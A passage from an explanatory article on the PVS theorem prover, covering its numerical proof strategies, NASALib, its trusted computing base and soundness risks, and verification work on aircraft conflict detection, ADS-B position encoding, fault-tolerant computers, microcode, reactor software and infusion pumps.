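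The user must supply the derivatives for this. In *A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker*, Cháves and Daumas avoid that requirement by carrying a polynomial and an error interval through the whole calculation, which loses some accuracy.

### Other methods and the MetiTarski oracle

Affine arithmetic tracks the source of each uncertainty. It writes a number x between 0 and 1 as 1/2 + e/2, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The expression 2x − x then simplifies to 1/2 + e/2, which is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2. Products are less exact. For x(1 − x), the usual rule gives 0 to 1/2 because it replaces e² with a new unknown between −1 and 1.

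Bernstein polynomials are another way to bound a polynomial. One can write any polynomial of degree two as

a(1 − x)² + 2bx(1 − x) + cx².

For x between 0 and 1, (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x² are never negative and add up to 1. A polynomial written as a(1 − x)² + 2bx(1 − x) + cx² is therefore a weighted average of a, b and c, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. For x(1 − x), these coefficients are 0, 1/2 and 0, which gives a range of 0 to 1/2. Cutting the interval in half and rewriting the polynomial on each half gives coefficients of 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, 1/4, 0. The range is then 0 to 1/4, which is exact. The method also works with several variables.

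Sturm's theorem gives the exact number of roots that a polynomial in one variable has in an interval. For example, to prove that x(1 − x) is less than 1 for x between 0 and 1, one can show that p = x² − x + 1 is positive there. The method starts a list with p and its derivative, 2x − 1, then divides p by the derivative and adds the negative of the remainder, which is −3/4. The values in the list are 1, −1 and −3/4 at x = 0, and 1, 1 and −3/4 at x = 1. The sign changes once along the list in each case. The number of roots between 0 and 1 is the difference between these two counts, which is zero. Since p is positive at 0 and has no roots in the interval, it is positive throughout. Tarski's theorem extends the method to systems of several polynomial inequalities in the same variable.

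NASA provides all of these as PVS strategies and classifies them by whether they produce proofs:

| Strategy | What it can prove | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `numerical`, `interval` | Bounds on expressions, including functions such as sine and logarithm | Produces a proof |
| `affine` | Bounds on polynomials in several variables | Produces a proof |
| `bernstein` | Bounds on polynomials in several variables | Produces a proof |
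| `sturm` | Inequalities about a polynomial in one variable | Produces a proof |
| `tarski` | Systems of polynomial inequalities in one variable | Produces a proof |
| `metit` | Inequalities about real-valued functions | Oracle |

The last strategy, `metit`, sends the goal to MetiTarski, a separate automatic theorem prover. PVS treats MetiTarski as an oracle, meaning that it accepts the answer without checking it. Anyone who relies on a theorem proved this way must trust MetiTarski as well as PVS.

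Even the proof-producing strategies do not reduce everything to elementary steps. Daumas and colleagues describe one, `numerical`, which proves anew for each expression that the calculated interval must contain the true value. Calculating the interval by symbolic proof steps would be extremely slow, so PVS translates the calculation into Lisp, the language PVS is written in, and runs it there. The user must therefore trust the translation and the Lisp compiler. Cháves and Daumas note that, as a safeguard, proofs can use only Lisp code that PVS generated from a PVS definition, not code that users attach to PVS functions themselves.

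### What NASALib contains

These strategies are part of NASALib, which also contains much of the mathematics that PVS users would otherwise have to develop themselves. Its subjects include calculus, trigonometry, vectors, matrices, probability, graphs and differential equations. It also has libraries for floating-point arithmetic, fault-tolerant protocols and air traffic conflicts, but none for neural networks. NASA's (2014) list of theorems for version 6.0.9 includes the fundamental theorem of calculus, Taylor's theorem and the infinitude of primes.

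Published figures for its size differ widely:

| Source | Libraries | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, version 6.0.9 (2014) | 42 | Not stated |
| Masci and Muñoz (2019) | Not stated | Over 100,000 theorems and definitions |
| NASA, version 7.1 (2020) | 53 | Almost 30,000 proved lemmas and theorems |
| NASA, current description | 62 | About 38,000 proved formulas |

The best current figure is about 38,000 proved formulas in 62 libraries. It probably includes TCCs, because PVS lists them alongside lemmas when it reports which proofs succeeded. It excludes several large developments that NASA now distributes separately, such as its DAIDALUS software for keeping unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic.

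Masci and Muñoz (2019) give the figure of 100,000 in *An Integrated Development Environment for the Prototype Verification System* to show why users need help finding things in the library. It includes definitions as well as theorems, with no breakdown. If there were fewer than 30,000 theorems at the time, definitions must have outnumbered them by more than two to one. That ratio seems high, so the figure is at best a rough guide to the size of the library and is little help in judging how much of it has been proved.

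As with the turn-rate formula, proofs have replaced some of the axioms in NASALib. Its trigonometry library once relied on axioms but now defines the functions by infinite series and proves their properties. The library `complex_ax` still treats complex numbers axiomatically, so anyone who uses it should check which axioms their theorems depend on.

### What a PVS user has to trust

The trusted computing base of a system is the part on which its security depends. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, credits John Rushby, later one of PVS's developers, with introducing the idea in 1981. For a proof, the trusted base is all the software in which a bug could allow a false theorem to be proved.

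Some provers, including HOL Light and Isabelle, keep this base very small by letting only the kernel, a small part of the program, create theorems. Automatic methods of any complexity must justify each result to the kernel in elementary steps, so a bug in the automation may make a proof fail but can't get a false theorem accepted. *QED at Large* mentions one project that aimed to build the smallest practical checker for proofs about machine code and needed fewer than 2,700 lines.

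PVS has no small trusted kernel that checks every proof. Crow and colleagues point out that its basic proof steps are large compared with those of many other provers, with induction, rewriting and arithmetic all available as single commands. When `assert` closes a goal, nothing else in PVS checks the decision procedures' answer. The typechecker must also be trusted, because if it failed to generate a type-correctness condition (TCC), nobody would know there was something to prove.

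An independent program could make up for a large trusted base by re-checking finished proofs, but it would need a record of every step. Kohlhase and Rabe (2020), in *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries*, translated the libraries of six provers into a common format. For PVS, they exported the prelude and NASALib. The definitions and theorems were easy to export because Sam Owre had already built a good export facility. They concluded that a complete export of the proofs was impossible, because PVS saves the commands that the user typed but not what the decision procedures did in response, leaving large gaps between the recorded steps. Among the other five systems, Mizar and IMPS, which is no longer in active use, had similar gaps. Coq's proofs leave out computations, but a checker can repeat them.

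In 2017, Frédéric Gilbert modified PVS to record its reasoning in more detail as it ran. An independent checker, Dedukti, could then check proofs written in a limited part of the PVS language. Some steps still rested on unverified assumptions, which Gilbert passed to MetiTarski.

Re-checking can go wrong too. Kohlhase and Rabe warn that exporters often report success because of their own bugs. An exporter that accidentally writes only empty files will pass every check, and this can be surprisingly hard to notice among thousands of files about unfamiliar mathematics.

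### Do soundness bugs matter in practice?

A soundness bug is an error that allows a prover to accept a false theorem. Users have found such bugs in PVS over the years, and SRI has fixed them. SRI also tests new versions of PVS on NASALib, which Kohlhase and Rabe describe as the main regression test for PVS. This testing is good at catching changes that break existing proofs but much worse at catching soundness bugs, because a prover that accepted every statement would pass.

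The usual defence is that verification projects go wrong for reasons other than soundness bugs. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, argued in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a project, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He was talking about provers in general, and since Isabelle has a small kernel, he had no obvious reason to play down the risk. PVS's developers had a similar experience in their flight-control work. On this view, powerful automation improves safety overall because it leaves people more time to get the specification right.

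The arctangent example supports Paulson's point. The arctangent series begins x − x³/3 + x⁵/5, but the polynomial that Daumas and colleagues verified subtracts the last term instead of adding it, almost certainly by mistake. The wrong sign raises the largest error to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, more than two thousand times what it would otherwise be. Their theorem is still true because it allows an error of 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶, so a prover with the smallest possible kernel would also have accepted it.

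Still, the defence relies on the failures that people have noticed. People often discover that a model is wrong when they compare it with the real system, but a false theorem that PVS accepted could remain in a library for years if no other program can check its proof. The defence also assumes that users are unlikely to hit a soundness bug by accident, since they normally have an informal argument in mind and would be suspicious if a proof succeeded without it. That assumption is less reassuring when a program, such as a language model, tries thousands of command sequences and keeps whichever one PVS accepts.

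## What has PVS been used to verify?

PVS users have proved theorems about algorithms, published standards, and hardware and software in use. A theorem about an algorithm covers every program that follows the algorithm, but it doesn't show that any particular program does. A theorem about a standard can show that equipment meeting all of the standard's requirements may still give wrong answers.

Finding an error that reviewers and testers had missed is better evidence that a verification effort was worthwhile than finishing a proof, especially if an outsider can check the error. A finished proof is weak evidence because the system might have been just as correct without the effort.

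### Predicting conflicts between aircraft

US regulations tell pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Muñoz (2015) points out in *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems* that a pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The rule gives no distance because it relies on the pilot's judgement. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to judge by eye, so its software needs a numerical definition of "well clear".

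NASA Langley had already spent years on a simpler form of the problem, in which a conflict means that one aircraft will enter an imaginary cylinder around another. Let s be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the relative position after t seconds is s + tv, and the two are closest at

t = −(s · v) / v²

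where s · v is the dot product, which is negative while the aircraft are closing. In the earlier example with sideways motion, s = (1000, 0) and v = (−50, 50), so the formula gives 50,000 / 5,000 = 10 seconds, the correct answer that the function `tau` missed.

NASA's *Airborne Coordinated Conflict Resolution and Detection (ACCoRD)* describes a collection of PVS proofs about algorithms that detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. The detection algorithm is correct and complete, meaning that it reports a conflict exactly when one lies ahead on the aircraft's straight paths. The resolution algorithm suggests a change of direction, speed or climb rate that resolves the conflict whether one aircraft manoeuvres or both do. Without a guarantee for the second case, two aircraft could turn into each other while trying to avoid a collision. ACCoRD also includes proved safety margins for use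 when errors in the measured direction and speed are unknown but bounded.

All of this is about algorithms. NASA offers software prototypes of ACCoRD but warns that they are not suitable for a real system.

### Defining "well clear"

For unmanned aircraft, a US research panel adopted a definition that uses time as well as distance. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, give the default thresholds. Two aircraft violate it when their altitudes differ by at most 450 feet (137 metres) and at least one of the following is true:

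- They are at most 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) apart horizontally.
- They will pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and a quantity called modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds.

The definition also allows for a vertical time threshold, but its default value of zero switches it off. With D for the distance of 4,000 feet, modified tau is

τ = (D² − s²) / (s · v)

for aircraft that are closing. It resembles the simple estimate of range divided by closing speed, but it reaches zero when the aircraft are D apart instead of when they meet.

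To predict a violation, the software has to find when τ will fall to 35 seconds. Replacing s with s + tv and multiplying out gives a quadratic condition on the time t:

v²t² + (2 s · v + 35v²)t + s² + 35 s · v − D² ≤ 0

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 3,000 metres apart and flying straight at each other with a closing speed of 50 metres per second. The condition first holds after 12.5 seconds, when they are about 2,376 metres apart. If both could stay on course without colliding, the violation would end after 84.4 seconds, when they would be 1,219 metres apart and moving away from each other.

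The panel had several candidate definitions. According to Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, it at first considered experimental evidence, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. NASA's formal methods team instead listed properties that any good definition should have, and tried to prove or disprove them in PVS:

| Property | Meaning | Practical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Both aircraft calculate the same status | Neither has more responsibility than the other |
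| Local convexity | On straight paths, there is at most one period of violation | An alert does not vanish and then return |
| Convergence | That period includes the moment of closest approach | An alert does not end while the danger is still growing |
| Extensibility | Smaller thresholds give a smaller region inside the larger one | Alerts become steadily more severe |
| Inclusion | The region contains the one used by TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners | The pilot hears about the problem before TCAS intervenes |

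Because v² is positive, the quadratic above is at or below zero for one continuous period. The aircraft are also within D of each other for one continuous period. When they first come within D, s² equals D² and the quadratic reduces to 35 s · v, which is negative because they are still closing. The two periods therefore overlap and form a single one. The altitude condition also holds for one continuous period, and the overlap of two continuous periods is continuous, so local convexity holds.

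Muñoz reports that the panel came to regard symmetry, local convexity and inclusion as necessary, and that they helped the panel discard two of the three proposed definitions. If so, PVS influenced a safety rule before anyone had built equipment to implement it. Both this account and Dutle's come from the team that proposed the properties.

### DAIDALUS and what its proofs assume

DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) is NASA's software for applying the definition. It predicts violations, issues alerts and shows the remote pilot which manoeuvres to avoid. It finds these by checking possible manoeuvres in small steps, such as turning by one degree, two degrees and so on, at a default rate of three degrees per second, then flying straight. If every option leads to a violation, it looks for the manoeuvres that restore a safe distance soonest.

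The central theorems rule out both missed and false warnings within the model. The predicted period of violation contains exactly the times at which the aircraft will be in violation. Muñoz and colleagues explain that DAIDALUS marks a turn as a conflict if and only if the turn would cause a violation within the system's lookahead time. Dutle adds a theorem that the system issues an alert if and only if the aircraft's current course is among those it tells the pilot to avoid.

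The model assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity and that the reported positions and speeds are exact. It also replaces the curved Earth with a flat plane that touches it at the unmanned aircraft's position. The software recalculates whenever new data arrive, but the theorems apply to each calculation separately. They do not guarantee that a pilot who follows the advice will stay well clear of an aircraft that keeps turning. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes a later version that accounts for sensor errors.

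RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, chose DAIDALUS as the reference implementation for detect-and-avoid systems. NASA's *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* says it is included in Appendix G of the standard, DO-365. Dutle says it is part of systems already in use, such as the US Navy's Guardian. This shows that people outside NASA found the software useful, but not that the proofs caught errors that testing would have missed.

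Other researchers have since used the same definition to try out their own tools. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a well-clear monitor written in Copilot, a language for programs that monitor a system as it runs. That project verified the monitor with CopilotVerifier, not PVS.

### Reporting a position in 35 bits

Detect-and-avoid software needs the positions of other aircraft, which many aircraft broadcast by ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). Each message has only 35 bits for latitude and longitude. One bit gives the message's format, leaving 17 for each coordinate. Seventeen bits can distinguish 131,072 values, so dividing the whole globe into that many steps would give a precision of only about 300 metres.

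Compact Position Reporting (CPR) achieves a resolution of about 5 metres by leaving out information that the receiver can work out. It divides latitude into zones of 6 degrees, or about 360 nautical miles, and each zone into 131,072 bins. The message contains only the bin number, and the receiver determines the zone. Longitude works the same way, except that the number of zones falls from 59 at the equator to one near the poles to keep the zones roughly equal in width.

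The receiver can find the zone in two ways. In local decoding, it starts from a reference position near the aircraft, such as the last known one, and picks the nearest position that fits the message. In global decoding, it needs no reference position but combines two messages, one in each of the two formats that aircraft alternate between. The even format uses the 60 zones already described, and the odd format uses 59 slightly larger zones. Only one pair of zones fits both bin numbers if the aircraft has not moved too far between messages.

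Pilots and manufacturers had reported aircraft appearing in the wrong place, and an official at the US Federal Aviation Administration suggested that NASA's formal methods team investigate. The standard for reporting aircraft positions required the reference position for local decoding to be within half a zone of the aircraft. In *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues tried to prove in PVS that this requirement was enough to ensure correct decoding, and found that it was not.

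Their counterexample is easy to check by hand. An aircraft is at latitude 5.99999997765 degrees, just below the top of the first zone, and the reference position is at 2.99999998882 degrees. They are slightly less than 3 degrees apart, so they meet the requirement. To encode the latitude, the aircraft calculates how far it is through the zone and rounds to the nearest bin:

131,072 × (5.99999997765 / 6) = 131,071.9995, which rounds to 131,072.

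There is no bin 131,072, so the number wraps around to 0, the first bin of the next zone. The receiver then looks for the latitude with bin number 0 that is nearest to the reference position. The candidates are 0 and 6 degrees, and 0 is very slightly closer, so the receiver places the aircraft on the equator, about 360 nautical miles from its true position.

The standard mistakenly measured the distance to the aircraft instead of to the centre of its bin, which can be up to half a bin further away. Dutle and colleagues proved that local decoding works if the limit is half a zone minus half a bin.

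Global decoding had a similar fault. The standard limited the distance between the two positions to half the difference in size between an odd and an even zone, about 3 nautical miles. In the PVS counterexample, an aircraft sends an even message from 30.4576 degrees and an odd one from 30.5085 degrees. The receiver calculates a zone number of 4 instead of 5 and puts the first position at 24.4576 degrees. Reducing the limit by the width of one odd bin fixes this.

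The standard enforced the global limit indirectly, by requiring the two messages to arrive within ten seconds of each other. An aircraft flying at 1,100 knots covers about 3 nautical miles in that time, so the rule depends on an assumption about speed. Dutle and colleagues proposed using three alternating messages and comparing the first with the last, which would allow more time between messages and work for faster aircraft.

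Anyone with a calculator can confirm these errors in the published standard, but they probably don't explain most of the complaints. Half a zone is 333 kilometres and half a bin is about 2.5 metres, so the local decoding error occurs only when an aircraft is almost exactly at the limit. Rounding is a more likely cause. When Dutle and colleagues ran the standard formula in single-precision arithmetic on latitudes from the standard's own test tables, 162 of 232 encodings were wrong. Receivers can also apply local decoding beyond its limit of 180 nautical miles. uAvionix, which makes ADS-B receivers, warns that one of its models is so sensitive that users should not establish an aircraft's first position by local decoding from the receiver's own location.

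The first proof covered only messages from aircraft in flight. Dutle, Moscato and colleagues extended it to all four message types in *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*. For example, messages from aircraft on the ground are accurate to 1.25 metres, but the reference position must be within about an eighth of a zone. The theorems assume that arithmetic is exact and that the aircraft's own position data is correct. The team also wrote two versions of the algorithm in C. According to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, these became the reference implementations in the international standard, ED-102B/DO-260C. The next section explains how the team connected them to the PVS proofs.

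### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary that an unmanned aircraft must not cross. The usual way to test whether a point is inside a polygon is to draw a ray from the point and count the edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

This method can fail at corners. For example, a ray drawn upwards from the centre of a diamond with corners at (0, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) meets two edges at the top corner. If the program counts both, the total is even, so it classifies the centre as outside the diamond.

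PolyCARP, NASA's library of polygon algorithms, avoids the problem by moving the corners a small distance before counting. It also rejects polygons if their corners are not in anticlockwise order, if any corner is too sharp, or if edges that do not meet come too close together. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2018) describe the PVS proofs in *The MINERVA Software Development Process*. One theorem is that if the aircraft has left its permitted area, the algorithm suggests a recovery point inside it. This does not guarantee that the aircraft can reach that point or that the way there is free of obstacles.

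Narkawicz and colleagues say that the proofs need little more than basic algebra. The difficulty is the number of special cases, which are easy to overlook in a proof on paper. The team also reports finding four bugs in the Java, C++ and Python versions of PolyCARP, including one in the function that finds the nearest edge. They found the bugs by comparing the programs' results with those of the verified PVS algorithms, rather than by proof alone. Only the developers have reported these bugs.

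In *Algorithms for Collision Detection Between a Point and a Moving Polygon*, Narkawicz and Hagen used PVS to verify functions that predict whether an aircraft will enter a moving region, such as an area of bad weather.

*Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal, Slagel et al., 2026) applies PVS to collisions between a fixed obstacle and a polygon that follows a known path without rotating. Checking every position along the path would be impossible, so the method follows the corners at the edge of the area that the polygon sweeps out. An obstacle between the paths of two opposite corners is at risk of being hit.

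Checking only the paths of the corners can miss an obstacle. Suppose a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high moves along the curve y = x². An obstacle at (0, −0.5) lies below the paths of all four corners, yet the rectangle covers it when its centre is at (0, 0). The method therefore also checks the whole rectangle at each point where the relevant corners change, which here is the bottom of the curve.

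Kheterpal and colleagues had proved the method on paper and written a Python program for it, but the program could still contain bugs. It now produces a PVS theorem and proof for each result, so PVS can check the answer without anyone having to trust the unverified Python code. The theorem states that an obstacle the program reports as safe is safe. So far this works only for rectangles with specific numerical dimensions, on paths given by a formula.

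### Rules written for pilots

The right-of-way rules determine which of two aircraft must give way. If their paths converge, the one on the other's right has priority. If they meet "head-on, or nearly so", both must turn right. An aircraft being overtaken has priority.

Pilots can apply right-of-way rules with common sense, but software needs a definition of which angles count as "nearly" head-on. Carreño, Moscato, Masci and Dutle addressed this in *Interpretation and formalization of the right-of-way rules* (2022), which NASA lists among its PVS research. As the title suggests, this work requires choosing an interpretation of the rules before proving anything. PVS can then prove what follows from that interpretation, but only lawyers and regulators can decide whether the interpretation is correct.

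### Computers that disagree

A flight control system often has several computers so that it can keep working if one fails. The computers must agree on their inputs, which is difficult because a faulty computer may send different values to different neighbours. Suppose computer A sends a sensor reading to B and C, and any one of the three may be faulty. If B receives 5 from A, but C reports receiving 7 from A, B cannot determine whether A sent different values or C misreported.

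With a fourth computer, the working ones can pass on what they received and take a majority vote. In general, this method needs at least 3m + 1 computers to survive m faults of the worst kind. That is expensive, and many faults are less troublesome. For example, a computer that sends nothing is easy to detect.

Philip Thambidurai and You-Keun Park published an algorithm that took advantage of this difference. Patrick Lincoln and John Rushby of SRI found a serious flaw in it while trying to verify it, and then used PVS to prove a corrected version. This version works if the number of computers is greater than

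2a + 2s + b + r

where a is the number of worst-case faults, s the number of computers that send the same wrong value to everybody, b the number of faults that everybody can detect, and r the number of rounds of passing values on, which must be at least a. One worst-case fault and one detectable fault require five computers, compared with seven if both count as worst-case faults.

This is probably the flawed algorithm that the PVS developers meant when they wrote about the lessons of their flight-control work. They reported the error themselves, but as with CPR, others can check it, because a single sequence of messages that leads to disagreement shows that the algorithm is wrong.

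The proof assumes that messages arrive on time and that the number of faults stays within the limit. No theorem about the algorithm can establish whether a real aircraft will stay within that limit, because that depends on how often its parts fail and whether they fail together.

### Microcode in the AAMP5

In the mid-1990s, Owre and colleagues described the verification of the AAMP5 as the most substantial use of PVS up to then. The AAMP5 was a commercial microprocessor with about 500,000 transistors, designed by the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins. The proofs covered its microcode, the low-level program inside a chip that carries out each instruction as a series of smaller steps.

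The team described the processor in PVS at two levels. The upper level specified what each instruction should do from a programmer's point of view, such as adding two numbers and storing the result. The lower level specified how data moved between the processor's internal registers in each clock cycle. The team aimed to prove that an instruction's microcode always had the effect described at the upper level, but did this only for selected instructions. The proofs did not cover the circuits below the register level, so they would not have revealed a badly connected transistor.

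Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins and Mandayam Srivas of SRI described the results in *Formal verification of the AAMP5 microprocessor* (1995). Writing the specification exposed two errors in the microcode before any proof began. As a test, Rockwell Collins had left two more errors in the microcode it gave SRI, and the proofs exposed both. One was a real error that the company had discovered only after making the first chips, and the company had designed the other to be hard to find by inspection, testing or simulation.

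This is some of the best evidence that PVS can find errors that other methods miss. The people doing the proofs had not planted the errors, and the company's normal checks had already missed one of them. However, the test was small, and planted errors may not be typical of those designers make. Careful specification also exposed two of the four errors, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required a theorem prover.

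### Reactor shutdown and infusion pumps

The Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario uses computers to shut down its reactors if measurements leave the safe range. Canada's nuclear regulator delayed the station's first licence until reviewers had compared the original software with its requirements by hand. For a later redesign, engineers wrote the requirements and the software design as tables and used PVS to help prove that the design matched the requirements.

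Tables suit this kind of software because a small gap can have serious consequences. Suppose a shutdown signal should turn on when a reading is above 100, turn off when it is below 95, and otherwise stay as it was. If the designer writes the last condition as "greater than 95 and at most 100", the table doesn't specify what happens at exactly 95, and PVS would generate a false TCC for it.

The proofs compared the design with the requirements. Checking that the code followed the design was a separate task, and neither check could show that the requirements themselves would keep the reactor safe. The published accounts come mainly from people involved in the work. They are stronger evidence that engineers can use PVS on an industrial project than that PVS found errors other checks would have missed.

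An infusion pump delivers a drug at a rate set by a nurse, and the danger may lie in how its buttons and display work. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) mentions some rules for displaying doses. A pump should show 1 mg rather than 1.0 mg, which someone could misread as 10, and 0.5 mg rather than .5 mg, which someone could misread as 5.

Jean also reviews earlier research with PVS, including work by a group that included Paolo Masci and Harold Thimbleby. The group translated a pump's source code into PVS and built a model of how the interface behaved. They used a technique of Rushby's, grouping the possible states into a few larger sets and proving which sets each action can lead to. They then checked the model against rules for good design and used it to generate tests for the real device. One reported problem was that a pump ignored the decimal point in numbers above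 100, so typing 100.1 would set the value to 1,001 without any warning.

The fault is in the software of a real medical device, and a user can reproduce it by pressing the buttons. Jean finds the group's results convincing, even though they modelled only part of the software, but notes that the method needs human guidance and specialist knowledge. In another study, Rukšėnas and colleagues, including Masci, verified pump interfaces by splitting the requirements into smaller ones and proving each, though they were concerned that the smaller requirements might be inconsistent with one another.

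Jean's own project used SPARK Ada, a programming language with its own proof tools, to model the T34 syringe pump. The pump's display can show "Check Syringe" directly above "Loaded Correctly", which an inexperienced nurse might read as an instruction to check a syringe that is already in place. A prover can establish when each message appears, but a person has to notice that the wording is confusing.

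## How does a proof reach the code that runs?

Most of the theorems in the previous section concern exact real numbers and idealised algorithms, whereas an aircraft runs compiled code that rounds its results. To connect the two, engineers write down what the system must do and check that the PVS model behaves as they intended. They then turn the model into a program, account for its rounding errors and compile it. PVS can help with every step except compilation, though it often provides something weaker than a proof.

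### Requirements in restricted English

Requirements usually start as ordinary English, which is often ambiguous. With NASA's FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), engineers write them in FRETish, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into logic. A simplified version of an example from Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, is:

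```
In flight mode, when range <= 250 the aircraft shall
within 3 seconds satisfy alert
```

The sentence has five fields: a scope (in flight mode), a condition (the range is at most 250), a component (the aircraft), a timing (within 3 seconds) and a response (the alert). FRET translates the sentence into a formula of metric temporal logic, which has operators such as "at some moment in the last 3 seconds". The formula is several lines long even for a requirement this simple, and few engineers could check it by eye.

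Conrad and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of a FRETish requirement directly in PVS, as the set of all system histories that satisfy it. They then proved that FRET's formula is true of exactly the histories in this set. FRETish had eight scopes, two options for the condition and ten timings, for a total of 160 combinations. The team proved the timings and scopes separately, so a new timing doesn't require 16 new proofs.

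The definition also resolves ambiguities in the English. Suppose an intruder comes within range at second 10 and stays there until second 60. The condition triggers the requirement once, when it becomes true at second 10, and the alert then has to be on at some moment in the next 3 seconds. An alert that starts at second 12 and stops at second 13 is enough, even though the intruder stays close for another 47 seconds. An engineer who wants the alert to continue must specify that separately. If the aircraft leaves flight mode at second 12, it need not raise an alert.

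PVS cannot prove that this definition matches what FRET's designers intended. As a check, Conrad and colleagues ran it on 10,000 generated cases and compared the results with those of FRET's existing test software.

FRETish has since gained an optional field for probabilities, as *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes. An ordinary FRET formula is true or false of a single history, but a probability concerns many possible futures, so the extension required a different logic (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, 2025). The 2022 proof does not cover the extension. Users can also arrange requirements as parents and children, but according to *Plenty to FRET About* this only organises them, so a system could meet every child requirement and still violate the parent, unless someone proves otherwise.

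*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports on four projects that used FRETish requirements in model checkers, theorem provers and monitors. It describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods, and translating the requirements cannot help with that.

### Running the specification

An engineer can often see that a specification is wrong by trying it out. PVSio, an extension to PVS, translates function definitions into executable code so that a user can enter an input and see the output. The definition must include a way to calculate the answer, so a function defined only as "the smallest member of the set" will not run. For functions like sine, which have no exact finite calculation, users can attach their own code, which is good enough for tests but not for proofs.

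NASA's MINERVA process uses PVSio to compare handwritten programs with verified algorithms. Developers first prove the algorithm correct in PVS. They then translate it by hand into a language such as Java, keeping the same functions and inputs, and run both versions on many test cases. Narkawicz and colleagues tested PolyCARP, the geofence library, on 500 polygons with 200 points each. They made the polygons by randomly changing 18 basic shapes, and placed many of the points on or very near corners and edges, where they expected mistakes.

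The four bugs in the previous section were all translation errors in the Java or C++ code. Two loops stopped one step early and ignored the last edge or corner. One function returned the wrong variable after two attempts to find a recovery point had failed. Another compared a vector with itself instead of with its neighbour, which made a test always true. The effects could be large. For one point near the last edge of a polygon, PVS gave a recovery point 1.9 metres away, while the Java program gave one 696 metres away.

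A test on a badly formed polygon exposed the wrong variable. The software is supposed to reject such polygons in normal use, so testing only well-formed ones might have missed the error. After the fixes, the programs' results matched those of PVS on all 500 polygons.

MINERVA is a testing method, so it cannot rule out one bad input in 360 trillion. Its advantage is a reliable source of correct answers, which random tests of the Pentium would have needed. Narkawicz and colleagues present it as a lighter alternative to proving the code correct.

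### Simulating the surroundings

A controller can follow its specification and still behave badly when connected to the thing it controls. Engineers often study this with Simulink, a commercial tool that models continuous processes as connected blocks. Bernardeschi, Domenici and Masci (2017), in *A PVS-Simulink Integrated Environment for Model-Based Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, linked a PVS model of a pacemaker to a Simulink model of the human heart. The two simulations exchange messages as they run, so nobody has to translate either model into the other's language. Heart specialists can watch the simulation and object if it looks wrong, and the researchers can prove theorems about the same pacemaker model, such as that its response to heart signals is deterministic.

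*Formal Verification in the Loop to Enhance Verification of Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Bernardeschi, Domenici and Saponara, 2019) fits formal proof into the usual stages of development. Engineers simulate a model of the whole system, then simulate the control program, then run the program on its real processor, and finally connect the finished controller to an emulated machine. In this work, the proofs belong to the first stage. The later stages, which involve the actual code, still depend on simulation and testing.

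One of their examples shows why it helps to have both. A valve lets water out of a tank and closes steadily over one second, so the outflow after t seconds is C(1 − t), where C is the outflow at the start. The total outflow is

∫₀¹ C(1 − t) dt = C/2.

The PVS theorem is therefore that, with no water coming in, the level stays above the minimum if it starts more than C/2 above that minimum. The theorem covers all times, but after one second the formula gives the valve a negative opening, and water flows back into the tank. The theorem is still true then, but it no longer describes a real valve. A plot of the simulated water level would show it rising.

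### How rounding picks the wrong branch

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form, so in standard double precision 0.3 − (0.1 + 0.2) comes out as about −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0.

Such a small error can matter a great deal if the program then makes a comparison. Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, in *Rigorous Floating-Point Round-Off Error Analysis in PRECiSA 4.0*, give the example of a function that estimates when two aircraft will be at the same altitude. In PVS notation:

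```
tcoa(s, v: real): real = IF s * v < 0 THEN -(s / v) ELSE -1 ENDIF
```

`s` is the altitude of one aircraft relative to the other, and `v` is its relative vertical speed. If `s` and `v` have opposite signs, the altitudes are converging and the function returns the time until they are equal. Otherwise it returns −1.

Suppose one aircraft is 1,000 metres above another and climbing at 0.3 metres per second. The lower aircraft is climbing at 0.1 metres per second through air that is itself rising at 0.2 metres per second. The gap never changes, so the correct answer is −1. But the program calculates `v` as −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the product as −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁴. Because the product is negative, the program takes the wrong branch and returns 1.8 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 570 billion years.

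That answer is probably harmless, since "never" and "in 570 billion years" both mean nobody needs to act. But in a geofence, the same kind of error could put an aircraft on the wrong side of the boundary. A comparison whose result can change because of rounding is called an unstable test.

### Bounding the error with PRECiSA

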